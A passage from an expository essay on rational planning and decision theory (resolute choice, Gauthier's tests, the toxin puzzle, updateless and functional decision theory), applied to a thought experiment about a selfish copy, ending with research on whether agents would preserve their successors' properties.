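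Suppose this person prefers the certain $2,400 to the gamble, because even a small risk of ending up with nothing bothers them. When they will probably win nothing anyway, one percentage point matters less to them, and they prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. They also prefer that 33 per cent chance to Down. Nobody who maximises expected utility could have all these preferences, because the two long shots are the certain $2,400 and the gamble, each mixed with the same 66 per cent chance of nothing.

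| Chooser | First choice | Second choice, if reached | Prospect at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Up, planning to gamble | Takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Down | None | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Up, planning to gamble | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500 |

The myopic chooser ends up with a dollar less than if they had chosen Down, whatever happens. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and chooses Down. Only the resolute chooser gets the prospect that all three liked best at the start.

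McClennen explained the differences by three conditions that a rational planner might be expected to meet. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets them out roughly as follows:

- **Dynamic consistency:** as in Huttegger and Rothfus, a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable later.
- **Coincidence of normal and extensive form:** the person aims at the same outcome whether they choose step by step or settle everything in a single choice at the start.
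- **Separability:** at each point, the person chooses as they would if they were facing the remaining options for the first time, with no past and no branches left behind.

People whose preferences fit expected utility theory and stay stable can meet all three conditions. The person in the example has to give one up. The myopic chooser gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser gives up the second condition, since they would have picked the 33 per cent chance of $2,500 if they could have made both choices at once. The resolute chooser gives up separability, since they gamble at the second choice but would have taken the $2,400 if offered the same two options with no earlier choice.

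Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers differ in the same way in the copying case. If the original could settle the whole plan at once, using a device that automatically hands over the 2 units, it would choose to give. A chooser who respects separability considers only the options now available, so it keeps the units. A myopic original plans to give but then keeps them. A sophisticated one foresees this and pays for the device if it costs less than half a unit. A resolute one gives without the device.

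### Risks that are over

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a prize a person can no longer win may still matter to them if their preferences depart from expected utility theory. This would violate separability, which can look like common sense because it is hard to see why such a prize should affect what the person does next.

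His main case is a dynamic version of the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Raiffa had shown how to spread these choices over time. A person draws a ball from an urn that holds 11 white balls and 89 orange ones. They receive a fixed prize if the ball is orange, and choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million if it is white.

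| Prize for an orange ball | If they plan to take the certain $1 million | If they plan to gamble | Usual preference beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million | Take the $1 million |
| Nothing | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million | Gamble |

Once the person has drawn a white ball, they face the same two options in both versions. If they decide afresh, they will choose the same way in both, and so will abandon their plan in one of them.

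Machina argued that someone who draws a white ball need not decide afresh. They have just run an 89 per cent risk of drawing an orange one. Machina described that risk as gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but denied that this made it irrelevant. The person can still compare the complete gambles they faced at the start, including the part that has already played out, and will then keep to the plan. Lotito considers this approach substantially the same as McClennen's, though Machina formalised it differently.

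Machina also gave a more everyday example. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. Machina expects her to tell him that he has had his chance.

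One could say the same to the chooser in the copying case, who had an even chance of being the copy that receives 2 units. If it still considers the whole original gamble, it values a rule of giving at 1 and a rule of keeping at 0.5, so it gives. But the mother has wanted a fair procedure all along and loses nothing by sticking to the result, whereas the chooser cares about only one of the two copies and loses by giving. Machina's argument also concerns people with unusual attitudes to risk. A selfish chooser may have no such attitudes, in which case it has no reason to take its earlier risk into account.

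### Would every self gain?

McClennen defended resoluteness mainly on the grounds that it benefits the chooser. A sophisticated chooser has to settle for a worse plan or arrange some form of binding, which can take a good deal of time, energy and money, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Resolute choosers don't have to spend these resources. McClennen therefore thought that a person's earlier and later selves could both do better by cooperating than by treating each other as opponents.

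The $2,400 example doesn't support this last claim. If chance takes the resolute chooser to the second choice, they would then prefer the $2,401 that Down would have brought to the gamble they are about to take. If chance goes the other way, they have nothing instead of $1. Resoluteness therefore serves only the self who made the plan, because the chooser wishes they had gone Down as soon as they know which way chance went, much like the Beauty who regretted her commitment under either name.

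The argument is stronger when the alternative is to bind oneself at a loss. The impatient person plans to wait for $150 but takes $100 on the day. Ten weeks ahead, they can bind themselves to wait by accepting $130 instead of $150. In the copying case, suppose binding leaves each copy 0.4 units worse off after it wakes. The table shows the value of each option to the earlier and the later self.

| | Impatient person, ten weeks ahead | Impatient person, on the day | Original, before the copying | Chooser |
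|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan without binding | 12.5 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| Bind at a cost | 10.8 | 65 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| No plan and no binding | 9.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |

In both cases, the earlier self would rather bind a later self it can't trust than do nothing, so the later self ends up bound. Both selves do better with resoluteness than with binding. The chooser gets 0 instead of −0.4, and the other copy gets 2 instead of 1.6. So McClennen's argument applies to copies as well as to impatient people, as long as the original could and would have bound them.

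That is a substantial condition. If the original had no device, or only one that used up more than half a unit, an untrustworthy chooser would have ended up with 1, and resoluteness would leave it one unit worse off. When the condition holds, the argument gives the original a reason to want to become resolute and the chooser a reason to be glad that nobody bound it. But by the time the chooser decides, nobody can bind it any more, and it can still take the 1 unit.

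### Paying the driver who has already stopped

Gauthier reached a similar position by studying agreements. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he recommended constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people they expect to cooperate in return, provided that this leaves them better off than if nobody cooperated. A straightforward maximiser, by contrast, defects whenever they would gain by it.

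Constrained maximisers profit only if others can to some extent see what they are like. Take the game in which both copies choose, where the possible payoffs are 3 for taking advantage of a giver, 2 for mutual giving, 1 for mutual keeping and 0 for giving to someone who keeps. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in a population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of their own kind. On average, constrained maximisers get

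1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

and straightforward maximisers get 1 + 2*rq*. If half the population is of each kind, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximisers do better, with 1.3 against 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, they do worse, with 1.25 against 1.3.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard example, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert. The only driver for miles will take them home in return for a reward, but the traveller can't pay until they get there and can't lie convincingly. If they know they will see no point in paying once they are safe, they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves without them. If the rescue is worth $10,000 to the traveller and the reward is $100, a traveller who would pay gains $9,900, and one who wouldn't pay gains nothing.

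*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) uses a farming example with the same structure, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops ripen next week and a neighbour's a week later, and both do better if they help each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and so gains nothing by returning the neighbour's help. If the neighbour can foresee this, they will each harvest alone.

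### Gauthier's two tests

Gauthier at first thought that if a plan or disposition offered the best prospects when a person adopted it, it was rational to act on it later. Parfit (2001) describes a case that makes this hard to accept. Someone tries to enslave a neighbour by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The neighbour can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and can reasonably expect this to work because the threatener can see that the neighbour has this disposition. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless the neighbour hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, the neighbour should ignore this threat too, knowing that they will both die.

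By 1994, Gauthier had added a stricter test. At the moment of acting, the person must expect that carrying out the plan will leave them better off than if they had never adopted any such plan. In one of his examples, someone offers $100 for an object and realizes after receiving it that the owner would have accepted $50. They should still pay the $100, because the object is worth that much to them and they would not have got it without making an offer. In another, someone promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview. They may break the promise, because they would have been better off promising nothing.

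The stricter test also rules out carrying out most threats. Gauthier imagines two neighbours who maintain a lane together. One proposes to stop helping, and the other threatens to let the whole lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and the second neighbour carries it out, that neighbour ends up with no lane. Without the threat, the second neighbour would have maintained the lane alone and still had the use of it.

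He then considers a promise that turns out badly through no fault of the person who made it. A farmer gets 5 if nobody helps anyone. If the neighbour helps and the farmer returns the help, the farmer has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with 8 and a 20 per cent chance of ending up with 0, an average of 6.4. The neighbour gets 9 without any exchange, 10 if both help, and 0 if only the neighbour helps. Beforehand, both therefore expect to gain from a promise to return the help. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise brings 0 instead of 5, and the stricter test allows the farmer to break it. The neighbour can foresee this, so helping is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, less than the 9 from refusing. The neighbour therefore refuses, and they end up with 9 and 5 instead of an expected 10 and 6.4.

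Gauthier accepted this result, although his early test would have avoided it. He reasoned that the promise seemed likely to serve the unlucky farmer's aims when the farmer made it, but the farmer now knows that it hasn't.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the benefit of a plan is completely separate from carrying it out. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, and the money would arrive hours before the time to drink. Most people would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But they know that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking will bring them only the illness, and it is hard to intend to do something when one expects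 to see no reason to do it.

Gauthier argues that drinking the toxin is rational, because someone who drinks has a million dollars and a day's illness, which is much better than never having formed the intention. He also imagines that the billionaire would accept a contraption that straps the person to a couch all night, with a tube in their mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would accept a wretched night for a million dollars. If so, he says, it must be rational simply to decide to drink and get a good night's sleep.

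In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy denies that an act is rational just because it was rational to intend it. Levy rejects two arguments for that view, Gauthier's and one that treats the intention as a promise to oneself. The example of a person strapped to a couch doesn't settle the matter either, because that person never has to decide whether to drink. Someone who wakes up in their own bed does have to decide, and they already have the money.

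### The tests applied to copies

One can apply Gauthier's stricter test to copies, which he did not discuss, and to the farmer who has promised to share a lucky harvest in a single season.

| Case | Result of keeping to the plan | Result if there had been no plan | Passes the stricter test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller who pays the driver | Rescue, less $100 | Stranded | Yes |
| Person who drinks the toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
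| Gauthier's unlucky farmer | 0 | 5 | No |
| Farmer with the lucky harvest | 7.07 | 10 | No |
| Chooser in the copying case | 0 | 1 | No |

The traveller and the toxin drinker have already benefited from their intentions by the time they must act on them, whereas the chooser has received nothing. The chooser's plan passes Gauthier's early test, since giving was the better rule beforehand, but clearly fails the later one. Ana's agreement to say nay also fails the later test if the deciders would otherwise all have said yea, because by her updated estimate the charity would have received more without the agreement.

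The stricter test may be too strict. If neighbours agreed to rebuild whichever of their houses burned down, those whose houses survived a fire could all refuse to help, like the lucky farmer. People who follow the test therefore can't insure each other in this way, even though they all want to.

Gauthier's partial remedy is to judge a general policy rather than a single promise. A company that retaliates against every competitor who undercuts its prices may lose money on one occasion but still be better off than if it had never had the policy. The same could be true of neighbours who insure each other for decades.

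This would help some copies too. Suppose a chooser expects to go through the copying machine *k* more times, with an even chance of being the chooser each time. Under a policy of giving, it gets nothing now and expects *k* units later. Without the policy, it gets 1 unit now and expects *k*/2 later, so the policy is at least as good if *k* is 2 or more. But someone who is copied only once has no later rounds to make up for the loss, and neither does a copy that has been the chooser every time and is now in its last round. Gauthier holds that nobody can rationally adopt a policy that might require a sacrifice larger than everything they gain from it, so even a policy of giving in repeated copying would have to exempt that copy.

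He ends by conceding that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's life will go best as judged from every point in time. The copying case supports this, because the early test benefits the original and harms the chooser, while the later test does the opposite.

### Is a resolution only a change of preference?

A common objection to resolute choice is a dilemma. When the time comes, either the chooser prefers to give, all things considered, or it doesn't. If it does, the resolution has changed what it wants, and any chooser with those wants would give, whether or not it had made a plan. If it doesn't but gives anyway, it gives up a unit for something it doesn't want, which seems irrational. The only other possibility is that the resolution has left the chooser unable to keep the unit, which would be a form of binding.

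McClennen answers by rejecting separability. The objection assumes that a chooser's real preference is whatever it would choose if it faced the options with no history. A resolute agent values an option differently when it is part of a plan already under way. But McClennen's position is unclear. Lotito describes resolute choosers as evaluating their options differently from people who meet them afresh, but also as sometimes choosing what they "disprefer". The first description suggests that their preferences have changed, and the second that they act against their preferences.

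For selfish copies, accepting that the preference has changed does little harm. Resolute choice is then one way of giving one's successors different values, which Armstrong had already recommended. The original would still want to make this change, and the chooser would give without any conflict. But if the original tried and failed, the chooser would remember the resolution without feeling any inclination to keep it, and McClennen's theory would offer that chooser little reason to do so.

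Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, offers a more limited defence. People with little time and information depend on plans to organise their lives, and they lose that benefit if they reconsider their plans whenever their preferences shift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that planners should consider how they will see matters when the plan is over, and should generally not depart from it in ways they will regret. This condition supports keeping a resolution to save for retirement. It doesn't support drinking the toxin, and Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about that case. In the copying case, it doesn't support giving either, because a selfish chooser who keeps 1 unit will never regret it.

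In later work, Bratman moved closer to accepting that the preference changes. He suggested that when someone is rationally required to keep to a plan against their current preferences, they may also be under rational pressure to change those preferences. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he adds that the usefulness of being a planner does not fully explain why one should follow a plan in a particular case, so he also appeals to self-governance, both at a given moment and over time. With copies, it is unclear whose self-governance is at stake. The chooser can regard the original's plan as its own because it remembers making it. It could also claim to be governing itself when it looks after the only person it now cares about.

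Richard Holton, who works on the philosophy of willpower, argues that people form resolutions because they expect temptation to distort their judgement later, so it can be rational to have a habit of acting on them without reconsidering. This avoids the dilemma, since someone who doesn't reconsider never compares the plan with a preference against it. But the chooser's judgement isn't distorted. It can calmly work out that keeping is worth 1 to it and giving is worth 0, and working this out already involves reconsidering the plan.

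A deeper objection applies to both McClennen and Gauthier, who defend their methods of choosing by how well their followers do. Verbeek takes up David Velleman's argument that this begs the question. If choosing a method of choice is itself a practical decision, one needs a method for making it, and that method is what is in dispute. Verbeek concludes that success counts for something but neither proves a method rational nor is necessary for it to be rational, and that myopic, sophisticated and resolute planning may each be acceptable in some circumstances. Gauthier would answer that actions have no standard like the one truth sets for beliefs, so methods of deliberation have to be judged by what they do for the person who uses them. This is a reasonable answer for the traveller in the desert, who does well by being trustworthy from start to finish. For copies, it shifts the disagreement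 to whose success counts, because the original and the chooser have different people in mind.

Resolute choice also requires an earlier resolution. A person who entered the machine without thinking about it would have adopted no plan, so their chooser would have no plan to keep to. McClennen considered whether it might be enough that the person would have resolved on a plan if they had thought about it in advance. If that is enough, actually adopting the plan no longer matters, and the chooser's reason to give comes entirely from how good the plan would have looked beforehand.

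## Updateless choice: acting on the policy that was best beforehand

Updateless decision theory makes an earlier resolution unnecessary. Agents who follow it do what the best policy prescribes for their position, and they judge policies by the probabilities they had before learning that position. It doesn't matter whether they ever thought about the situation in advance. The procedure has four steps:

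1. List the policies, each of which fixes an act for every position the agent might occupy.
2. Score each policy by multiplying the prior probability of each possible world by the utility of what would happen there under that policy, then adding up the results.
3. Pick the policy with the highest score.
4. Carry out the act that this policy prescribes for the position the agent has observed.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out updateless choice formally. The agent uses its observation only at the last step, so it could score the policies once and afterwards look up what to do.

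An updateless agent can still respond to what it learns, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. For a doctor, for example, the best policy is to operate only after a positive test. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which introduced updateless decision theory, gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent states how likely the next ball is to be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy gives the same answers as ordinary Bayesian updating. The agent always states the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn.

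### Counterfactual mugging

The two methods can disagree when the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes the standard case. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

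| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it has had no chance to promise or bind itself to pay. Omega will never come back, and paying changes nothing else. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

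Paying can still be the better policy if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *q*. If the coin lands heads, someone who would pay receives the $10,000 with probability *q*, and someone who would refuse receives it with probability 1 − *q*. Paying is the better policy whenever 10,000 × (2*q* − 1) > 100, which is true for any accuracy above 50.5 per cent.

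One of Nesov's readers offered a more familiar case. A company sells $100 lottery tickets, and one of the last two is certain to win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Another reader agreed that you owe it to him, and a third noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. This case differs from Omega's game in two ways: you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and he might have given you the winnings even if you were the sort of person who wouldn't have repaid him.

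In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain. An agent can pay here without caring about the world that didn't happen. It only needs to reason that its decision after tails shows what it would have decided after heads, and therefore whether Omega will reward it now. Nesov's game offers no such reward once the coin has landed tails.

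The original game also separates updateless choice from resolute choice.

| Chooser | Knew about the game before the toss | First hears of it after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Refuses unless bound | Refuses |
| Resolute | Pays if they resolved to | Has no plan to keep |
| Follows Gauthier's stricter test | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless | Pays | Pays |

The rule sets no limit on what the agent must give up. Readers of Nesov's post imagined Omega asking for fifteen murders after a coin toss that would have brought the secret of safe artificial intelligence had it landed the other way. One reader said they would commit the murders. Another replied that anyone who seems to face such an offer has more likely gone insane. That doubt about whether to believe Omega may be a good reason to refuse in practice, but it doesn't settle what to do if Omega is telling the truth.

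### From Dai's proposal to functional decision theory

Dai described the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sense data as input and returns an output. A possible world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points. The agent considers how each world would turn out if it returned a particular output for the input it has received. In counterfactual mugging, the heads world contains Omega's prediction of what the agent does after tails, so the agent's response to tails affects both worlds. The agent can ignore any world that its response doesn't affect, without setting that world's probability to zero.

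Yudkowsky was working on a related idea, timeless decision theory. As he summarized it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), agents should choose as though they controlled the logical output of an abstract computation rather than a single physical act. This would explain how a choice can matter in two places at once, as when two computers run the same program.

Dai's first version chose the response to each input separately, which can go wrong when the responses have to fit together. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again after learning that this is the second time. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability *r*, pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*)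 and pressing red is worth 5*r*. It therefore presses red whenever *r* is above 2/3, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. In 2010 Dai corrected this by having the agent compare whole policies, as in the four steps above, which makes it press green both times.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory, which Dai regards as a variant of updateless decision theory. Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if they took one box, while a functional decision theorist asks what would happen if functional decision theory recommended taking one box. In that case, every agent who follows the theory would take one box, and a good predictor would have foreseen it.

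Schwarz objects that nobody has explained how to answer this question. If the theory recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two is like supposing that 7 is even. Mathematicians who suppose something impossible are willing to derive anything from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the theory recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the main open question for their theory. Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes", which could be true and has no impossible consequences.

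### Cohesive decision theory

A similar rule arose in academic philosophy from a dispute about binding oneself to future choices. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offering them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. She gains 1 unit from the whole apple and loses 10, which leaves her with −9. The three philosophers blamed this result on her inability to bind herself, not on her way of deciding.

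Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that giving Eve a way to bind herself puts her in a different situation, and that doing well in it doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she can't bind herself. Meacham describes an alternative called cohesive decision theory. It uses the agent's initial credences and utilities to rank strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent then does what the top-ranked strategy prescribes for the current problem. Under this theory, Eve may take the first hundred pieces, which make up almost the whole apple, and stop. Meacham points out that she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment to do this, unlike the planners that Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen describe.

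Isaacs and Levinstein note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that cohesive and functional decision theory agree with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. But judging whole strategies can protect an agent from a mistake that evidential reasoners make. In a case from Arntzenius that Meacham discusses, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it.

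An evidential decision theorist who hears "you will win" prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because winning that bet pays $2 rather than $1. If they hear "you will lose", they still prefer the Red Sox, because they will lose only $1. They therefore always bet on the Red Sox, for an expected loss of 70 cents a game, or $7 in all. The best strategy is to bet on the Yankees whatever the predictor announces, for an expected gain of $7. A bettor who follows this strategy gains in the real world, not just in a counterfactual one.

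Cohesive decision theory has its own awkward results. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. Under the theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home because she would expect to drink if she went.

### What the rule assumes about copies

In the copying case, updateless choice recommends giving if policies are scored by the original's preferences, which give a policy of giving 1 and a policy of keeping 0.5. The procedure needs a utility function that assigns one number to each complete course of events. "What I get" doesn't provide one, because both copies exist in the same course of events and get different amounts.

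| What the utility function counts | Value of keeping | Value of giving | Recommended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of what the two copies get | 0.5 | 1 | Give |
| What the chooser gets | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| What the left-hand copy gets, if it is the chooser | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| What the left-hand copy gets, if the right-hand copy is the chooser | 0 | 2 | Give |

Declining to update on the chooser's position doesn't settle which function to use. Both copies were certain to exist, so the chooser, unlike the person facing Omega, has not ruled out a world in which somebody else gains. The procedure could be extended to average over positions as well as worlds, with even odds of being either copy. Giving would then score 1 even for an agent that wants only "what I get". But the even odds would then be weights on two people who both exist, and that weighting is the function in the table's first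 row. The original had a reason to use these weights, but it isn't clear that a selfish chooser does.

Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, accepts this limitation. Dai says the theory "solves" the instability of indexical values only by implicitly assuming that the agent has none, although people seem to have them. Dai also asks whether the theory is right to turn a dispute about belief into a difference in preferences, as it does in cases like Armstrong's coupons, and where those preferences are supposed to come from.

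Meacham's paper makes the choice of utilities explicit, though it doesn't discuss copies. The version of cohesive decision theory described above uses the agent's initial utilities. If these are the original's, the chooser should give. A second version uses the agent's current utilities and its current estimate of its initial credences. If the chooser now values only the copy it has turned out to be, it should keep under this version. Both versions disregard what the agent has learned when ranking strategies, so they differ here only because one uses the original's values and the other uses the copy's.

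Meacham also sketches a version that coordinates different agents by ranking plans that assign everyone a strategy. But each agent ranks these plans by its own utilities. In the game where both copies choose, the left-hand copy would rank highest the plan in which it keeps and the other gives, which gets it 3 units. The right-hand copy would prefer the opposite plan. If each followed its own favourite plan, both would keep and get 1 unit each.

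Kosoy, replying to Dai, says that her theory allows for agents that care only about their own observations, but that several copies of such an agent would value each other equally. She thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and calls not doing so a failure of rationality. But she admits that her theory also has a consequence that is hard for humans to accept. One way to accept it would be to hold that only the best-off of a person's copies matters, a view she dislikes.

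Schwarz would change the agent's preferences instead of the decision theory. A causal decision theorist who cares as much about a clone's prison sentence as about their own will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The same change would make the chooser give, so if an updateless chooser gives only when its utility function already counts both copies, Schwarz's proposal differs little from updateless choice in this case. The two differ in counterfactual mugging, where a causal decision theorist who cares about everyone alive still refuses to pay.

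### Which prior, and from what moment?

Even an agent with fixed values needs to know which prior probabilities to use when it evaluates policies. Nesov's readers invented a counterpart to Omega called No-mega, which asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the prior chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. If the two beings are equally likely, an updateless agent should refuse.

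A consistent updateless agent has to estimate how common Omega and No-mega were before it met either. If an agent who has met Omega instead uses the fact that No-mega is absent, the expected value of a policy of paying is again $4,950, and the agent should pay. But it is then updating on Omega's arrival and not on the coin, and it needs a reason to treat these facts differently. The usual reason for not updating on the coin is that Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after tails. That reason applies equally to Omega's arrival, because No-mega's payment depends on the same thing. One can reasonably say that Omega's game is only a thought experiment and that its rules exclude No-mega, but an agent applying the theory outside the thought experiment couldn't rely on that.

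Meacham considers three ways to understand "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but it seems arbitrary to give these so much authority. They could be the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence at all, which Meacham finds more attractive. Or they could be the credences of an ideal observer in the agent's situation.

These readings give different advice to an agent that has always known how the coin landed. Suppose someone builds an agent after Omega's coin has landed tails, with the result already in its memory. This agent never stood to gain from a policy of paying. It refuses to pay if it goes by its first credences, but if it goes by what it should believe without evidence, it gives heads an even chance and pays. The second answer fits the idea that an agent needs no past to be updateless, but paying can no longer be justified on the grounds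 that the agent's earlier self would have wanted the deal, since it had no earlier self.

Schwarz takes this idea further with the case of someone who knows that having children would make them miserable, but who would much rather live miserably than not exist. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, they would probably not have been born. According to Schwarz, the theory therefore tells them to have children, as if this could help secure an existence they already have. A causal decision theorist with the same father would not have children and would live a better life. A defender of functional decision theory could reply that the causal decision theorist benefits from having a father who reasoned differently from them, but this doesn't make the theory's advice easier to follow.

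Some critics ask why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by their old credences when they have better ones. Meacham answers that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences. Meacham thinks we should judge a decision theory by whether its advice is intuitively right, and that cohesive decision theory gives better advice than the standard theories in several cases. That defence is fair for Eve and the baseball bettor. It helps less with Omega, because people's intuitions about whether to pay differ.

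Demski and colleagues show that how much evidence an updateless agent ignores depends on the game. In their version, Omega asks for $10 or offers $100 depending on the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. All biases are equally likely beforehand, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to use them and pay only if the chance of the unlucky side is below 10/11. Ten unlucky practice tosses in a row would raise that chance to 11/12, so the agent would refuse. If Omega instead considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, weighted by how likely each series was, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the tosses show. An updateless agent therefore uses evidence in the ordinary way unless somebody's response to its policy gives it a reason not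 to.

### Facts that one could work out

Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of pi, as Yudkowsky did in the green-room dilemma. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit might consider odd and even equally likely, and would then want to commit to paying. But the digit isn't random, so someone with enough time could have calculated it from the start, and a perfect reasoner's prior would give the correct answer a probability of 1. To pay after losing, an agent has to judge policies by the beliefs it had before doing the calculation, which researchers call logical updatelessness.

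Dai originally assumed that agents have a "mathematical intuition" that supplies such beliefs. In a 2023 post, Dai still listed the problem as unsolved and added that the theory assumes agents can inspect their own source code, which humans cannot do. Without that ability, it is hard for people to know how closely their decisions match anyone else's.

Demski and colleagues explain why the beliefs are a problem using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further thought. Before the reasoner has had time to think, these probabilities can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". With Nesov's stakes, an agent should pay if its prior gives the favourable digit a chance of more than about 1 per cent. It would therefore refuse if its first guess happened to be 0.5 per cent and pay if it happened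 to be 2 per cent, though neither guess would reflect any insight.

Demski and colleagues would like an agent to use its later calculations whenever this helps, as it uses the practice tosses in the first version of their coin game. But it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They suggest treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation. A statement describing all those beliefs is far longer than any statement the agent has yet assigned a probability to, so they need additional rules for beliefs about such statements. Demski and Martín Soto had previously built a logically updateless agent, but Demski and colleagues say it is not a very good one.

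### When agents endorse their successors

The person entering the copying machine wants to change what the chooser will do. *Understanding Trust* examines when agents would not want to make such changes. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them over time. Their practical interest is whether safeguards would survive in AI systems that could rewrite themselves.

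Their simplest theorem concerns agents that choose a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Then for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same behaviour without rewriting. The agent can choose either policy and both score the same, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

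The proof is short because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to rely on a later decision. Real agents have to work out many decisions as they arise, and can't predict in detail what they will conclude. Demski and colleagues therefore return to Dai's first version, which chooses one response at a time. They prove a similar result for it by assuming there are no traps like the red and green buttons. In a further theorem, the agent needs to know that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what those choices will be. The theorem also assumes that each act of self-modification changes at most one response, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

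Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches. The results support the claim that an updateless agent has no reason to bind itself, but the proofs use a single utility function throughout. In the copying case, the original and a selfish chooser have different utility functions, so the theorems are no reason for the original to trust the chooser.

### Learning too little and committing too soon

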